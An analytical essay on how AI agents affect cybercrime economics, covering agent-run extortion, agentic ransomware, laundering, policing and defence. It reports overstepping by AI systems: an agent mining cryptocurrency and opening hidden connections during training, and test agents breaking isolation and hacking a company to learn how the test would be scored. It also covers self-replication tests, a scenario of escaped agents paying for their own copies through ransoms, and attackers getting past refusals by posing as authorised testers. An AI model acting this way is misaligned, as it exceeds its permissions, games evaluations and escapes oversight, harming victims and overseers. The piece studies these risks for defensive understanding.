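The models have also taken over work that Carlini and colleagues had to do by hand. In the browser test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported 54 possible flaws but could not write exploits to prove them, so the researchers checked each one. By the end of 2025, agents could write working exploits for smart contracts, and each new flaw cost about $1,700 to find. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Carlini and colleagues' assumption that models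 cannot find new flaws in popular software is now out of date, so agents may cut the cost of attacking well-defended targets as well as obscure ones.

### Criminals who use agents

Criminals were already doing some of this in 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, collected passwords and copied files. Instead of encrypting the victims' files, the criminal threatened to publish the stolen data.

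The agent then read the victims' financial records to set each ransom, and wrote notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared ways to make money from the same theft. In one reconstructed example, the options were extorting the organisation, selling its data, threatening its major donors one by one, or combining these. This resembles the tailored extortion that Carlini and colleagues predicted the same year.

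Anthropic did not disclose whether anyone paid. At Coveware's 15% payment rate, 17 victims would produce two or three payments on average, and the criminal would have about a 6% chance of getting nothing, compared with 61% for an extortionist who attacks only three victims. Even if the agent only increased the number of attempts, it would have made the income much steadier.

A year later Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described several operators the company suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. One used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all the work, and in about 34 hours they also copied login tokens for more than 40 companies.

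These figures measure what the operators stole, and Anthropic gives much less detail about what they earned. One attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic can see only the misuse it detects on its own service. It studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but the number of accounts doesn't show how much money their users made.

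People still did some of the work. Anthropic found that humans generally chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had copied. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) reports similar findings by Sophos on the ransomware group Aur0ra. Its members broke into networks themselves, then gave agents the logins and told them to find passwords, backups and a route to full control. The members also installed the ransomware themselves. Victims from three of the networks where agents gained full control later appeared on the group's leak site, where gangs mostly name victims who have not paid.

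An affiliate of the Rhysida group divided the work in the same way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate’s AI Use in Cyber-Attacks*. Agents handled reconnaissance and tools, while people kept control of targets and sensitive actions. An attacker might divide the work this way because a mistake at the final stage can cost them the whole ransom.

### JadePuffer

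The operator of JadePuffer left that stage to the agent. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, July 2026) describes what Clark's company, Sysdig, called the first ransomware attack that a language model had carried out from start to finish. The agent entered a server through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than a year. The agent searched for passwords and keys, then moved to a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. After one failed login, it worked out the cause and had a fix running 31 seconds later.

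The extortion itself did not work. Sysdig reported no payment from the victim, and paying would not have restored the records, because the agent displayed the random encryption key once and never saved or sent it. The bitcoin address in the note is a standard example in technical documentation, which a model could have copied from its training data, but it is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark could not tell whether the model had invented the payment details or the operator controlled the wallet, so the 46 bitcoin are not evidence of ransoms.

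Sysdig has not identified the operator. Clark told reporters that a person set up the servers, supplied the database login and chose the victim, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. The login came from an earlier, separate break-in, according to Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human*. The attack therefore began with purchased or stolen access, like many ordinary ransomware attacks. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks the operator was an amateur, because a competent extortionist would have kept the key and given their own bitcoin address (Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*).

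Some caution about the whole account is reasonable. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* noted that neither the victim, the police nor another security firm had confirmed it, and that Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks. Clark also mentions text planted for the agent to read, which suggests the Langflow server was a decoy.

The same operator came back within weeks with better tools. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, links the two attacks by the email address in both ransom notes. The new ransomware locked its keys so that the operator could recover them later, and it targeted trained AI model files. Clark estimates that replacing one model costs $75,000 to $500,000, which gives the victim a reason to pay. But the agent again stole no data, and the ransomware had no leak site or payment page. Victims had to write to the email address and wait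 up to 48 hours for instructions, so someone still had to reply.

Carlini and colleagues argue that models' mistakes matter little to criminals, because if 10% of attacks fail, the criminal loses only 10% of the value. This holds for failed break-ins, since the agent can move on to the next victim. But a mistake in the payment step can affect every victim at once, as WannaCry's did, and word that paying does not bring files back makes other victims less willing to pay.

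The security firm ZeroFox judged that the attack code agents were producing at the time was unreliable and likely to lead to broken ransom demands. It had also seen no ready-made agent kits for sale in the first half of 2026, though Pogorelec's report of an autonomous hacking tool on criminal forums suggests this may already be out of date.

### Agents with no instructions to steal

Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba were training ROME, an agent with 30 billion parameters, to write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that during training the agent used some of the chips available to it to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either. The researchers learned of this from firewall alerts and at first suspected an outside intruder.

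Da Costa writes in *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining* that the model, ROME, had worked out that more computing power would improve its results. Mining fits that explanation poorly, because it uses up chips and produces coins, which would help only an agent that could spend them. The researchers called the behaviour a side effect of training. Da Costa gives no figure for the coins mined. ROME converted computing power to cryptocurrency, which is the easiest conversion, and there is no sign that it planned to use the proceeds.

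In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skill. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They were supposed to work in isolation, but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that the attack mainly served to find out how the test would be scored. The agents neither sought nor needed money because, like the spies who broke into SolarWinds' customers, they could use the information directly. Victims who refuse to pay and suspicious banks were therefore no obstacle.

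These incidents don't show how well an agent would do if someone told it to support itself. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests that measure whether agents could copy themselves and keep running. One of its four parts covers obtaining resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task. Models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass identity checks. In August 2026 the institute reported on agents using fake identities, which suggests that these checks are becoming less of an obstacle.

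### Refusal and reversal

Victims who refuse to pay deter attackers only if each attack costs enough to make failure expensive. The lowest payment rate at which an affiliate breaks even is:

*break-even payment rate = cost per victim ÷ (mean payment × share kept)*

An affiliate who keeps 80% of a $150,000 ransom and spends $5,000 on each victim breaks even if about 4% of victims pay. If agents cut the cost to $500 per victim, the affiliate breaks even if about 0.4% pay, or one in 240. Bans on payment and better backups would then reduce criminals' income without making attacks unprofitable, so they would be a weaker deterrent.

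Agents could also change how often victims pay. An agent that reads a victim's accounts can set a ransom the victim can afford, which human gangs often misjudge. Help Net Security reports that the train maker Stadler Rail rejected a demand for 10 million Swiss francs, about $12.3 million, from the Everest group. But unskilled operators with agents may lose more decryption keys and break more promises, which would make victims trust extortionists less. In the third quarter of 2026, when several gangs were already using agents, fewer than one in four of Coveware's cases ended in payment. So far there is no sign that agents have led more victims to pay.

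AI agents leave banks' power to stop or reverse transfers mostly intact. Carlini and colleagues' agent filled in the whole $500 transfer, but they note that the real bank asks customers to confirm payments to new recipients through a second channel. An agent that controls a customer's computer may not control their phone. It can get past an older defence, the bank's check for a familiar device, by working from the victim's own computer. The thief still needs an account to receive the money, and the cost of that account depends on how well false identities pass the bank's checks. Anthropic's 2025 report describes criminal services that use AI to create synthetic identities. If these identities become reliable, the shortage of money mules will ease, but the bank can still freeze an account that suddenly receives a large payment.

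### Laundering without cash

Agents add little to the early stages of laundering, which already cost almost nothing. They also do not increase the number of brokers who turn suspect coins into ordinary money, or make those brokers safer to deal with. A large theft would still take months to launder, because coins are hard to place in large amounts.

An operator whose main expense is computing power can skip the broker. Some small cloud firms accept cryptocurrency, so the operator can spend stolen coins directly on the chips that run the agents. Laundering is therefore a much smaller obstacle for an AI system that needs money only to keep running than for a criminal who wants to buy a house. But the system would have to find sellers who check neither the source of the coins nor the buyer's identity, and such sellers rarely have thousands of linked chips.

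### Staff, partners and police

Agents reduce the need for staff more than they ease any other limit. Conti paid testers to check, after every antivirus update, that its malware still escaped detection. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose agents monitor its tools and rebuild any that a security product detects. Agents also write code, read stolen files in any language and draft threats, which covers most of the jobs on Conti's payroll. They can't do work that requires physical presence or a legal name, such as collecting cash.

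A criminal who needs fewer people can also drop partners. Azazel, an affiliate of The Gentlemen, used an AI coding assistant to control a victim's machine, set up his own leak site and kept the proceeds from over two dozen victims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds*. An affiliate who already keeps 90% of each ransom earns only a ninth more by keeping everything. Azazel was unusually skilled, so AI may have had little to do with his leaving.

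Small groups are harder for police to catch because they have fewer members who might inform on them. But agents keep detailed records. Sophos reconstructed Aur0ra's attacks from files left by the coding assistant Cursor, including the members' instructions and typing slips that suggest they speak Russian. The Rhysida affiliate's exposed server held saved agent sessions. JadePuffer's agent left comments in its code explaining its choices, and Clark thinks defenders can use such comments to detect these attacks. These records could become as useful to investigators as Conti's chats were.

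Criminals who use a commercial model also depend on a company that can close their accounts and pass evidence to the police. Aur0ra's members got around the models' refusals by claiming that the attacks were authorised security tests, but the provider could still see their requests. Police action therefore becomes more effective against careless users of commercial models and less effective against people who run open models on hardware that no AI company monitors. If an agent has no human operator, police have nobody to arrest and would instead need to persuade a cloud firm to switch off the machines it runs on.

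### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use agents too. In July 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced plans for a "Cyber Shield" that would use AI agents to protect critical systems, according to Assured (2026). The agency warned that attackers would soon be able to run every stage of an intrusion without human help.

The attacks described here mostly relied on old flaws, weak passwords and exposed keys, which a defender's agent could find as easily as an attacker's. Sophos thinks that existing measures, such as installing updates promptly and strengthening login checks, still work if defenders respond quickly. But if a security company's staff start investigating an hour after an alert, they will be too late to stop an agent that corrects its mistakes in half a minute.

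Obscure software, by contrast, often has nobody defending it. Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws they found in browser extensions to the developers. One developer fixed the problem, and none of the others replied. AI defence therefore makes it harder to attack banks and large companies, whose staff will use it, but does much less to protect products that their makers have abandoned. If so, agents will lead criminals to target many small victims.

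### Escaped agents that pay their own way

In Ånestrand's (2025) scenario *AI 2027*, which branches off from an earlier forecast of the same name, AI systems first escape human control in mid-2026, after developers openly publish a sufficiently capable model. The escaped systems copy themselves onto rented computers and number about 100,000 by November. He expects 70% of them to concentrate on earning money, legally or illegally, and to spend most of it on more computing power. Another 20% work in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous aims and 3% set out to cause destruction.

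He expects money-seekers to dominate for two reasons. People launch many of them on purpose and give them starting funds. They also multiply fastest, because they put their income into more copies. A population of agents grows whenever:

*average income per copy > cost of running a copy*

This condition looks easy to meet at first. At November 2026 prices, an H100 costs about $71 a day to rent, or $25,800 a year. A $150,000 ransom would pay to run an agent on one chip for nearly six years. The agent pays no wages and may not need a launderer. It could fail with hundreds of victims and still earn enough to copy itself. Stolen computing power would lower its costs further, and governments would have to find every copy to stop it from spreading again.

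Income can also come from paid work rather than crime. Anthropic's 2025 report describes North Korean workers who hold remote jobs at technology companies but seem unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude. The workers are people, and handlers arrange their false identities, but a model largely did the work their employers paid for.

November has passed, and a human operator or a developer's test was behind every incident described here. The forecast was too early, but that does not refute its reasoning. The chain of events it described begins with a capable enough open model, and the growth condition does not depend on the date.

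The number of agents is a harder problem for the scenario than the timing. If each of 100,000 agents needs one H100, the rent comes to almost $2.6 billion a year, more than three times all the ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025. Covering it would take about 17,000 ransoms of $150,000 a year, nearly 12 times the number of incidents in FinCEN's reports for 2024. Early in 2027, when the scenario has a million escaped agents running a larger model, the rent would be at least $26 billion a year. Several agents can share a chip, and legal work would provide some of the income, but extortion at its current scale could not pay for that many agents.

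### More thieves sharing the same money

The opposing view is that cheap intrusion mainly adds competitors to a market whose size is limited by steps other than intrusion. Under Florêncio and Herley's argument about open entry, a trade worth $10 million a year supports 500 thieves who could each earn $20,000 elsewhere. If an agent were worth running for $2,000 a year, the same $10 million would support 5,000 agents. Victims would suffer many more attacks, and thieves as a group would be no richer.

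Recent evidence suggests that ransomware is already crowded. In 2025 the number of attacks claimed by ransomware gangs rose by half, while traced ransom payments hardly changed and ordinary access became cheaper. Gangs have also begun to rob each other. In September 2026 ShinyHunters broke into the leak site of Cl0p, a rival group, and demanded payment and a public apology, according to Help Net Security. Agents that can break into ten times as many companies would make this crowding worse, because the scarce steps come after the break-in.

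This view's weak point is its assumption that the available money is fixed. Extortionists have mostly ignored private individuals and victims whose language they can't read, because studying them cost more than they would pay. If agents make those people worth attacking, the total could grow along with the number of thieves. Faster fraud detection and AI defence would work against that growth, as Florêncio and Herley expect when theft increases.

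Attacks become more common under both views, but the views differ on the total that victims will pay. Chainalysis' initial count for 2026 will be the first to cover a full year in which several gangs used agents. A total still close to $800 million would support the crowding view, while a large rise spread over many small payments would suggest that agents are bringing in additional money. A few huge ransoms could also raise the total, but that would be weak evidence for either view.
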